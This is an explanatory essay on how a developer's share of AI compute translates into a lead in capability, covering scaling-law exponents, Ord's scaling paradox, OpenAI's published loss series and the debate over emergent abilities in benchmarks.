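# Logarithmic returns to compute: how a share of computing power translates into a lead in AI capability

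## What a share of compute is and how it could become a lead

Compute is the processing that goes into training and running AI models. Developers have improved their models in large part by using more of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading chips that do this processing. This concentration makes compute easier to count than talent or ideas, so it is a tempting measure of who is ahead. If one actor holds 60% of the world's AI compute, how far ahead is it?

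A 60% share of compute probably gives a smaller lead in AI capability than it sounds, because each further gain in a model's performance takes a multiple of the compute that the previous gain took. But a small lead in performance can still have large consequences, and people who agree that the lead would be smaller than it sounds disagree a good deal about those consequences.

### Training, inference and loss

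The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Chips differ in how many they can do per second, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts chip counts into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

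Developers use compute for training and inference. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict each next piece of text and adjusts the numbers to make the prediction a little better. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards answers and actions that succeed. Inference is running the finished model to get work out of it. It takes more compute when there are more users or when the model reasons for longer before it answers.

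Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Pretraining directly reduces loss, which falls so regularly as compute rises that researchers can fit a formula to it, called a scaling law. The scaling exponent in this formula determines how fast loss falls, and it is small.

### Linear, logarithmic and power-law relations

In a linear relation, doubling the input doubles the output. If one unit of compute serves 10 users, two units serve 20. Someone with 60 units serves one and a half times as many users as someone with 40.

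In a logarithmic relation, every doubling of the input adds the same amount to the output. If a model scores 50 points on a test with one unit of compute and gains 10 points per doubling, it scores 60 with two units, 70 with four and 80 with eight. The first 10-point gain takes one extra unit and the third takes four, because each gain requires twice as much extra compute as the one before.

In a power law, every doubling of compute multiplies the result by the same factor. If error is 100 with one unit of compute and falls by a tenth with each doubling, it falls to 90, then 81, then 72.9. The formula is error = 100 × C^(−0.152), where C is the number of units of compute. The exponent is −0.152 because 2^(−0.152) is about 0.9.

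Scaling laws for loss are power laws, but people in the industry tend to describe returns to compute as logarithmic. The two give nearly the same results when exponents are small and differences in compute are modest. With the invented exponent above, multiplying compute by 1.5 cuts error by 6.0% under the power law and 6.2% under the matching logarithm. Multiplying it by 12 cuts error by 31% and 38%, respectively.

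Under the logarithmic relation and the power law, unlike the linear relation, the comparison between two developers depends only on the ratio of their compute, not on the world's total. On the logarithmic test, a developer with 60 units of compute scores 10 × log₂(60/40), or about 5.8 points, higher than one with 40. If they have 600 and 400 units instead, the gap is still 5.8 points. Under the power law, the ratio of their errors also stays the same.

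This assumes that both sides use equally efficient algorithms. If they don't, the comparison should use effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A rival with 40 units of compute and algorithms 1.5 times as efficient as the leader's matches the leader's 60 units.

### From a share to a ratio

A share compares an actor with the total, but actors compete with individual rivals. Eight companies with 5% of the world's compute each will train eight smaller models, not one model with 40%, unless they pool their chips. Applying a scaling law therefore requires converting the share into a compute ratio, k, which is the leader's compute divided by that of one named rival. If the leader has share s and n rivals split the rest equally, then k = n × s / (1 − s).

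Three invented cases show how much depends on the rivals. The leader has 60% in each.

| Case | Rivals | Compute ratio (k) | Doublings ahead (log₂ k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one with 40% | 1.5 | about 0.6 |
| B | two with 20% each | 3 | about 1.6 |
| C | eight with 5% each | 12 | about 3.6 |

If returns are logarithmic, the last column is the one that matters, because it gives the number of equal steps between leader and rival. On the test above, a leader with 60% of the compute would be about 6 points ahead in case A, 16 in case B and 36 in case C. If all eight rivals in case C merged, it would immediately become case A, with no new chips.

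A majority of compute also has no special significance in these formulas. Moving from 49% to 51% against a single rival raises the ratio smoothly from 0.96 to 1.04, which leaves the leader only 0.06 of a doubling ahead. The large changes come at high shares. Being ten times ahead of a single rival takes a share of 91%, and going from 90% to 99% adds about three and a half doublings. But an actor with only 20% of the world's compute is also ten times ahead if its largest rival has 2%, which is a much larger lead than the majority holder has in case B. A bare majority is decisive in a parliament because a voting rule gives the larger side the whole decision. For 51% of compute to be decisive, the contest in which the models are used would need a comparable rule, because the scaling laws don't contain one.

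### Whose share

A figure such as 60% could be a country's share of compute or a company's, and it could count the chips an actor owns or the chips it uses. These shares differ greatly.

Google owns the most AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, while Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI's quarterly count, five American "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024. This combined share overstates the advantage each company has, because the five compete with one another and rent out much of their capacity, including to the developers of rival models.

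OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, so the compute a developer uses is a better guide to who can train the better model than the compute it owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute used by five leading developers at the end of 2025. The last two columns of the table follow from its median estimates.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median (90% interval) | Share among the five | OpenAI's ratio to it |
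|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 28% | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 26% | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 19% | 1.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 16% | 1.7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 10% | 2.8 |

No company here has a share near 60%, and OpenAI's ratio to its closest competitor is smaller than the one in case A. The order of the first two is also uncertain, because DeepMind's interval runs from well below OpenAI's median to well above it. Google owns about three times as much compute as DeepMind used, since around half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business and part of the rest runs things like the recommender systems behind advertising. OpenAI owns almost no compute, so Google's ratio to OpenAI is very large when measured by ownership, but it is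 about 0.9 when measured by use.

In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that these five laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15%. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations, among others. The operational total is uncertain because chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but the working stock was nearer 16 million or 12 million, depending on the installation delay.

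That could change quickly. In what You calls a naïve illustration, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years, passes 60% in just under four, and reaches about 80% within five. If they split the 60% evenly, though, their compute would be equal, a ratio of 1. You also doubts that the growth could go on for long after that, because the developers could then keep up their pace only if the whole chip industry grew as fast.

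Even for two companies on one date, k depends on what one counts. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for the end of 2025, and its memo to investors put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, which gives a ratio of 1.4. Converting power into H100-equivalents gives 1.5. The reported bills for rented compute over the year, $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic, give 2.4. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists several possible reasons for the mismatch: Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, its chips may be cheaper, or the accounting may differ. In doublings, the ratios range from 0.4 to 1.3, a wide spread for what ought to be the easiest number in the chain to establish.

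Total compute is also an imperfect measure of the compute used to improve models. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and training combined, while Anthropic used most of its compute for research and training. If so, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic was smaller in compute for developing new models than in total compute. Final training runs use only part of the research compute, and most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments.

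The H100-equivalent has its own limits because it rates a chip by peak arithmetic and ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot for inference. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Two fleets with equal H100-equivalents may therefore differ considerably in their capacity to serve users.

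The ratios between companies' compute change over time. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing by 3x per year, so the ratio of OpenAI's spending to Anthropic's has been falling by about a quarter a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Companies also rent compute from direct competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

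### Two readings of the same logarithm

In February 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he meant mainly training compute, data and inference compute. Taken alone, this relationship suggests that a large share of compute gives only a small lead. The leader is 0.6 of a step ahead in case A and fewer than four steps ahead even in case C.

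Later that month, in *Satya Nadella* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, where AI would create value. Nadella referred to Altman's logarithm and drew what sounds like the opposite lesson, that "whoever can do lots of compute is a big winner". There is a real argument for this, because if each step up takes a multiple of the compute used for the last, only those who can afford the multiples can climb. Even a short lead is then very expensive to close, since a rival in case C needs twelve times its present compute to make up 3.6 steps.

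Nadella, however, was talking about hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft that sell compute to whoever wants it, and he rejected the idea that one company would take the whole market. He said that business customers want several suppliers, that open-source models will act as a check on closed ones, and that governments will intervene if the technology proves as powerful as people claim. He expected more than one large winner and gave no opinion on how much better the best-equipped developer's model would be.

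Altman did not think the logarithm made compute a poor investment. His third observation was that the value to society of a linear increase in intelligence is "super-exponential", so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. *Intelligence = log(Compute)*, a post by the anonymous blogger "just a tourist", reduces the point to a toy equation. If intelligence is the logarithm of compute, and value is the exponential of intelligence, the two functions cancel and value is proportional to compute. The leader in case A would then get 1.5 times the value its rival gets, and the leader in case C 12 times. If value rises more slowly than this with intelligence, much of the logarithm's flattening remains, but if it rises faster, the leader's advantage in value would be larger than its advantage in compute. Neither Altman nor the blogger measures how value rises with intelligence,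 and the two readings differ mostly in what they assume about it.

A share of compute leads to power only through five steps. First, dividing it by a particular rival's share gives a ratio. Second, that ratio has to produce a difference in prediction error. The size of the difference depends on how far the error, or loss, falls when a developer multiplies its compute, which researchers have measured many times. Third, lower error has to show up as abilities, such as solving a problem or finishing a day's work unaided. Fourth, those abilities have to change outcomes in a market, a laboratory or a conflict, where the leader may also use its chips to run more copies of a model or to speed up its own research. Fifth, the outcomes have to give someone a political advantage that others cannot quickly undo.

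## How much prediction error falls when compute is multiplied

Researchers usually write the scaling law for loss in this form:

L(C) = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss of the best model that a developer can train with compute C. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 if the probability is 50% and 2.3 if it is 10%. The model's loss is the average over every token (a word or a piece of one) in a test text. Researchers also call this number log-perplexity, because perplexity is its exponential.

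L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Some loss would remain because no amount of training lets a model always predict which word a writer will choose. The rest, A × C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its size at one unit of compute, and α, the scaling exponent, sets how fast it falls as compute grows. Better algorithms, which raise effective compute, mainly lower A.

A typical estimate of α is 0.155. At that value, doubling compute multiplies reducible loss by 2^(−0.155), or 0.898, a cut of about 10%. Halving reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, or 2^(1/0.155).

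### Why "logarithmic" is only roughly right

Suppose a developer has reducible loss R and multiplies its compute by k. Its new reducible loss is

R × k^(−α) = R × (1 − α ln k + (α ln k)²/2 − …)

Dropping every term after α ln k leaves a logarithm. In case A this barely changes the result, because α ln k is 0.063 and the first dropped term is 0.002.

The logarithmic approximation becomes inaccurate for large increases in compute. For a thousandfold increase, it gives a cut in reducible loss of 107%, which is impossible, while the power law gives 66%. Under the approximation, reducible loss reaches zero at about 630 times the starting compute. The approximation also treats every doubling as equal, although under the power law the first removes 10% of the original reducible loss and the tenth only 4%. It is therefore reasonable for comparing two rivals on the same date, whose compute seldom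 differs by more than a factor of ten or so, but it overstates the gains from a decade of growth in compute.

### Two measurements of the exponent

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When they plotted loss against compute on logarithmic axes, the points fell close to a straight line, as they would for a power law. Their fit had no L₀ term, although they expected the line to flatten eventually. The exponent was 0.057 for the models as trained, and 0.050 after they corrected for inefficient batch sizes.

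Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only about 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for two years and trained very large models on comparatively little text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind came to a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

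L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the estimate of L₀. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so for a fixed amount of compute C, a larger model must be trained on less text. If a is the exponent on N and b is the exponent on D, the loss is lowest when N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and D grows as C^(a/(a+b)). Both terms then shrink as C^(−ab/(a+b)). With the unrounded values of a and b, about 0.339 and 0.285, ab/(a+b) is 0.155.

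"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" recommends increasing parameters and data in roughly equal proportion. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had four times the parameters and less than a quarter of the text. Chinchilla did better on most of the tests DeepMind ran.

Most of the apparent gap between 0.057 and 0.155 arises because the 2020 fit omits L₀, so its exponent describes how fast the whole loss falls, while the 2022 exponent describes only the reducible part. If reducible loss falls with exponent α, the whole loss falls at a local rate of α × (L − L₀)/L. With the 2022 values, this rate equals 0.057 when the loss is about 2.7, because the reducible part is then 37% of the total. Kaplan and colleagues measured losses from above 6 to below 3, on different text,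 so the two results differ less than their exponents do.

The 2020 and 2022 studies disagreed about model size, and Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the way the 2020 team had lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) during training. Two later studies found that this was mostly not the cause, though they still supported the 2022 advice on balancing parameters and data. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), pointed to the 2020 team's parameter count, which left out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers. In small models this table is a large part of the whole. When Pearce and Song simulated the 2022 study with small models and the 2020 way of counting, they got something close to the 2020 result. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), reproduced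 the 2020 finding by experiment, then removed the discrepancy by counting the compute in the network's last layer, shortening the warm-up at the start of training, and tuning the optimiser separately for each model size.

The 2022 study's exact numbers have held up less well. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI read the data points off one of the study's charts and fitted the formula again. Their exponents imply an α of about 0.178, which means that doubling compute cuts reducible loss by 12% and that halving the loss takes about 50 times the compute. This is a noticeable change, but the returns to compute are still modest.

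### What the three leaders gain

The table applies these exponents to a leader with 60% of compute, assuming that leader and rival use the same fraction of their compute for training and have equally good algorithms. The middle column also assumes that the rival has a model like Chinchilla. Under the 2022 formula, that model's loss is about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible.

| Case | Compute ratio (k) | Cut in reducible loss (α = 0.155) | Resulting cut in total loss | Cut in total loss by the 2020 fit (α = 0.057) |
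|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 6% | 0.8% | 2% |
| B | 3 | 16% | 2% | 6% |
| C | 12 | 32% | 4% | 13% |

The 2020 fit has the smaller exponent but gives larger cuts in total loss, because it has no irreducible term L₀ and so all of the loss can fall. Under that fit, doubling compute cuts total loss by about 4%, and halving the loss would take about 190,000 times the compute. Under the 2022 formula, no amount of compute would halve Chinchilla's total loss, because 1.69 of the 1.94 can't be removed.

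In case A, the leader has 60% of the world's compute, and its model's loss is about 0.015 lower than that of its only rival's model. The leader's model therefore gives the correct next token a 1.5% higher probability on average. In case C, the leader has twelve times the compute of each rival, but the probability its model gives the correct token is only about 8% higher.

### Ord's scaling paradox

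In January 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord used numbers like these to argue that the scaling laws show extremely poor returns to compute, even though people in the industry treated them as a reason to build ever larger models. He called this the scaling paradox. The famous charts look encouraging because their axes are logarithmic. On one of the 2020 charts, lowering loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would normally take such a figure as a sign that a method is close to brute force. Ord also argued that better algorithms have not changed the shape of the curve, because they lower the constant in front and leave the exponent unchanged.

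The 20th-power figure depends on measuring the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. For reducible loss alone, with α at 0.155, the compute required grows as roughly the 6.5th power of accuracy. That is still very steep, so Ord's central point holds.

Ord also noted that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With α at 0.155, a 70-fold increase cuts reducible loss by 48%, so a widely noticed jump in capability corresponds to roughly one halving. If each 70-fold increase counts as one generation, the leader is about a tenth of a generation ahead of its rival in case A, a quarter in case B and a little over half in case C. Algorithms also improved between generations, so the same increase in chips alone would have improved capability somewhat less.

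Ord did not conclude that scaling was a mistake. A company could still afford much larger training runs than anyone had attempted, and he, like Altman, thought that a model's value might rise far faster than its technical quality.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made the same two points with an example about AI-written computer programs. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. A budget of $1 billion would have raised it to about 80%, and $1 trillion to only 90%. Yet CSET warned that relatively small improvements might be enough to unlock valuable or dangerous capabilities. Today's models have long since passed these figures. Even at the time, record pass rates were higher than all of them because users had found better ways to apply existing models, which shows how much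 the formula leaves out.

A small fall in loss can matter because loss is an average. Most tokens are easy for any good model, such as the end of a common word, a closing bracket, or the "of" after "because". If the 0.015 advantage in case A came entirely from the one token in a hundred where the text takes a difficult step, the loss on those tokens would be lower by 1.5, making the right choice about 4.5 times as likely. This example is invented and doesn't measure where the gains go, but it shows that a 0.8% fall in loss is compatible with a model that is hardly better at anything and with one that is much better at a few things that count. Loss alone can't show which is the case. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 as an example of models with nearly equal loss that differ a lot in ability.

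### OpenAI's loss series

Until late 2026, outsiders had little frontier data to compare with these formulas because the leading companies kept their models' losses secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a series of figures going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity as a common measure for safety standards, and accepted that publishing the numbers would show competitors where OpenAI stood. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

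overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI has since gone below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce its major results in mathematics. By Raschka's definition, 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%. At 0.91 this is 40%, and at 0.76 it is 47%.

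These losses are far below the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated as the floor because OpenAI measured its models on its own computer code, which is more predictable than web text. Each kind of text has its own L₀, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the value for OpenAI's code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the series for METR, which evaluates AI models. They plotted 13 models by release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

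The figure of 7.1 is less certain than the acceleration itself. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The early line falls by only about 0.07 over its whole length, less than the 0.08 that separates GPT-3.5 from GPT-4, and it fits neither the early drop nor the long plateau well. Dividing by a slope so close to zero makes the ratio unstable. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

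Part of the plateau could also come from how OpenAI counts tokens. The company changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer puts 10% more text into each token, a model that predicts the same text as well as before has a 10% higher loss per token, so real progress of 10% would look like no progress. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it, but adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

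Ord has also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code would overstate their improvement. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Vladimir Ivanov, offers some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using code, web text and a miscellaneous set, all written after the models' training data ended. Perplexities on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, so the fall in prediction error is less likely to be specific to code. However, Ivanov tested no OpenAI models and used no text from a developer's private codebase.

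### More compute, better algorithms or late research

If the acceleration is real, the simplest explanation is that OpenAI trained with much more compute. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. Increasing model size could therefore produce part of the fall in loss a year before the apparent acceleration. The growth in OpenAI's total compute doesn't prove that size lowered loss again in 2026, because only part of that compute goes into pretraining.

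Better algorithms and better data would lower loss without new chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much compute such improvements have saved. They took a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models using different combinations of the two, and compared the results on easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and better model designs had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The gains were mostly independent, so together they equal about a 44-fold increase in compute, or a factor of 1.9 a year. With α at 0.155, this would lower reducible loss by about 9% a year.

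Steady progress of 9% a year can't produce a sudden break, so algorithms could explain the break only if OpenAI made a burst of progress that isn't in the public record. That is possible, since companies keep their best methods secret. Patel and Han also used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, about two million times less than GPT-4, and they think data quality may matter less for large models. They suspect that better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs workable.

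If so, compute and algorithms are hard to separate even in principle. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Such a technique would widen a compute leader's advantage. If its benefit rose smoothly between those two points, the leader in case C would have about 16 times its rivals' effective compute instead of 12, even though they all knew the technique.

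The third explanation is that OpenAI fell behind on pretraining and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. gw thinks that OpenAI then had far more compute than its last successful pretraining run had used, and could scale up quickly. A very large run takes three to four months, which fits in the five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat.

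The catch-up explanation is the most convincing of the three, mainly because it explains the plateau as well as the drop. Anthropic's curve gives it some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and that METR attributes part of the difference to Anthropic's steadier progress before then. A company that had never stalled would have less to catch up on. But catching up at OpenAI can't explain any faster fall in Anthropic's loss, so something both companies share, such as more compute or better methods, probably contributed.

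The explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall in loss since February combines two years of delayed gains with one year of new ones, so it should slow. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the mathematics results of September 2026, loss fell from 0.91 to about 0.76, or roughly 0.04 a year, a quarter of the recent rate. Pachocki instead expects progress to speed up, and thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

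### The missing compute axis

OpenAI's chart doesn't measure the returns to compute, because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on that axis. OpenAI has not published the training compute for each model, and without it nobody can fit α to the series or check whether the exponents from 2020 and 2022 still hold for frontier models.

We can't reliably estimate the increase in effective compute from the fall in loss either, because the estimate depends on L₀, which is unknown. If α is 0.155, then to reduce the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 OpenAI would have needed about 3 times as much effective compute with an L₀ of zero, about 19 times as much with an L₀ of 0.5, and about 70 times as much with an L₀ of 0.6.

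The same uncertainty affects a rival's position on OpenAI's scale. If the leader is at 0.76 and L₀ is between zero and 0.6, a rival in case A is between 0.77 and 0.81. A rival in case C could be anywhere from 0.84, which is well ahead of GPT-4, to 1.12, which is worse than GPT-3.5.

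## From prediction error to abilities: benchmark curves, sudden gains and later training

A lower loss matters only if it lets the model do more. Developers test this with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks whose answers are usually marked right or wrong. Scores don't change linearly with loss. A score can stay near zero while compute grows a hundredfold, then climb steeply, then level off just short of 100%. Two models whose losses differ by 1% can therefore score the same on one task and quite differently on another.

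### Why a steady fall in error gives a steep score

In some tasks, such as a long sum, one wrong step ruins the answer. If such a task has 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes it about 1% of the time. The success rate is 12% at 90% accuracy per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Raising accuracy per step by 19 points, from 80% to 99%, raises the success rate by about 80 points.

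Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, derive the general formula. Because loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, a model with loss L on a step gets that step right with probability e^(−L). L here is the reducible loss, on the assumption that a step with one right answer has almost no unpredictability of its own. If the task has T steps, and success on one doesn't affect the next, the chance of getting all of them right is e^(−L) multiplied by itself T times, or e^(−L×T). Replacing L with the scaling law A × C^(−α) gives

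accuracy = exp(−A × T × C^(−α))

The formula can be rearranged to compare two rivals without needing A, T or C. If the rival's accuracy is a and the leader has k times the rival's compute, the leader's accuracy is a raised to the power k^(−α). With α at 0.155 and three times the compute, as in case B, k^(−α) is 0.843, so if the rival scores 10%, the leader scores 0.10^0.843, or about 14%.

| Position on the curve | Accuracy before | Accuracy after compute triples | Gain in points | Successes multiplied by | Cut in failures |
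|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 2.1% | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1% |
| Lower slope | 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 | 1.4 | 5% |
| Midway | 37% | 43.2% | 6.2 | 1.2 | 10% |
| High | 90% | 91.5% | 1.5 | 1.02 | 15% |
| Near the top | 99% | 99.2% | 0.2 | 1.00 | 16% |

Every row has the same compute advantage and the same 16% cut in loss. Low on the curve, the leader succeeds twice as often as its rival, but both fail so often that a user would hardly notice the difference. Near the top, the leader makes 16% fewer mistakes, which would matter in an aircraft but doesn't show in the score. The gap in percentage points is widest when the rival succeeds about a third of the time.

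Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve for a longer task lies further to the right but is no steeper. A task twice as long needs half the loss per step for the same score, and therefore about 90 times the compute. Near the top of the curve, where the error rate is roughly L × T, Fogelson and colleagues get the same 90-fold increase in compute for halving the errors. Going from 99% to 99.9% would take about 2.8 million times the compute.

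This derivation explains the shape of benchmark curves well. Fogelson and colleagues point out that it produces an S-curve against the logarithm of compute, and that Owen (2024) and Ruan et al. (2024) found such curves in real benchmark scores.

It explains the speed much less well. At an α of 0.155, going from 10% to 90% takes about 440 million times the compute, and models' scores on many benchmarks have climbed with far smaller increases. Either the steps that decide a task improve much faster than the average token, or the steps aren't independent, or something other than pretraining is raising the scores, and there is evidence for all three.

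### The dispute over emergence

The best-known early example was arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) introduced GPT-3 in eight sizes. The second largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved fewer than 10% of three-digit additions, while the largest, with 175 billion, solved about 80%. OpenAI trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model used about 13.5 times the compute, close to the ratio in case C.

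Wei, Tay and colleagues collected cases like this in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Their examples included arithmetic, questions in Persian and multi-subject exams. In each, models of several sizes did no better than guessing, while larger ones scored well above chance. They also found that loss on some of these tasks improved with model size even where the score was flat.

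Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo built their reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), on that observation, arguing that the jump comes from how answers are scored. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the abilities labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of tokens needing changes to correct the answer, the jumps became smooth slopes. They also produced the effect deliberately by applying all-or-nothing scoring to image-recognition networks that nobody had thought of as emergent.

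Du, Zeng and colleagues then compared models by loss instead of size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models of several sizes and tested them repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On several harder benchmarks, including one of school mathematics problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. The turning point remained when they switched to scoring rules that give partial credit, which is hard to reconcile with the view that scoring rules alone explain sudden gains.

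The GPT-3 figures suggest that both sides were partly right. Under the formula above, multiplying compute by 13.5 should have raised a score of 10% to about 21%, but the larger model scored 80%. For the formula to give 80%, the error per step must have fallen with an exponent of at least 0.9, roughly six times the exponent for reducible loss as a whole. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo have a good case that the underlying improvement was smooth. But it was also much faster than the scaling law for average text would suggest, and the choice of scoring method can't explain that difference.

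Another reason not to dismiss emergence as an artefact of scoring is that much real work is marked all-or-nothing. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a program that is 98% correct may not run. If customers can use only complete answers, a supplier whose models never produce one gains little from years of smooth improvement in partial credit.

### Forecasting which ability comes next

If abilities appeared at known levels of loss, a government or a rival could predict from a training plan what the model would be able to do. Forecasters have predicted average performance across tasks much better than performance on single tasks.

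Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI predicted its pass rate on a subset of programming problems by extrapolating from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also describes a reasoning task on which earlier models had been getting worse as they grew. Extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 suddenly did well.

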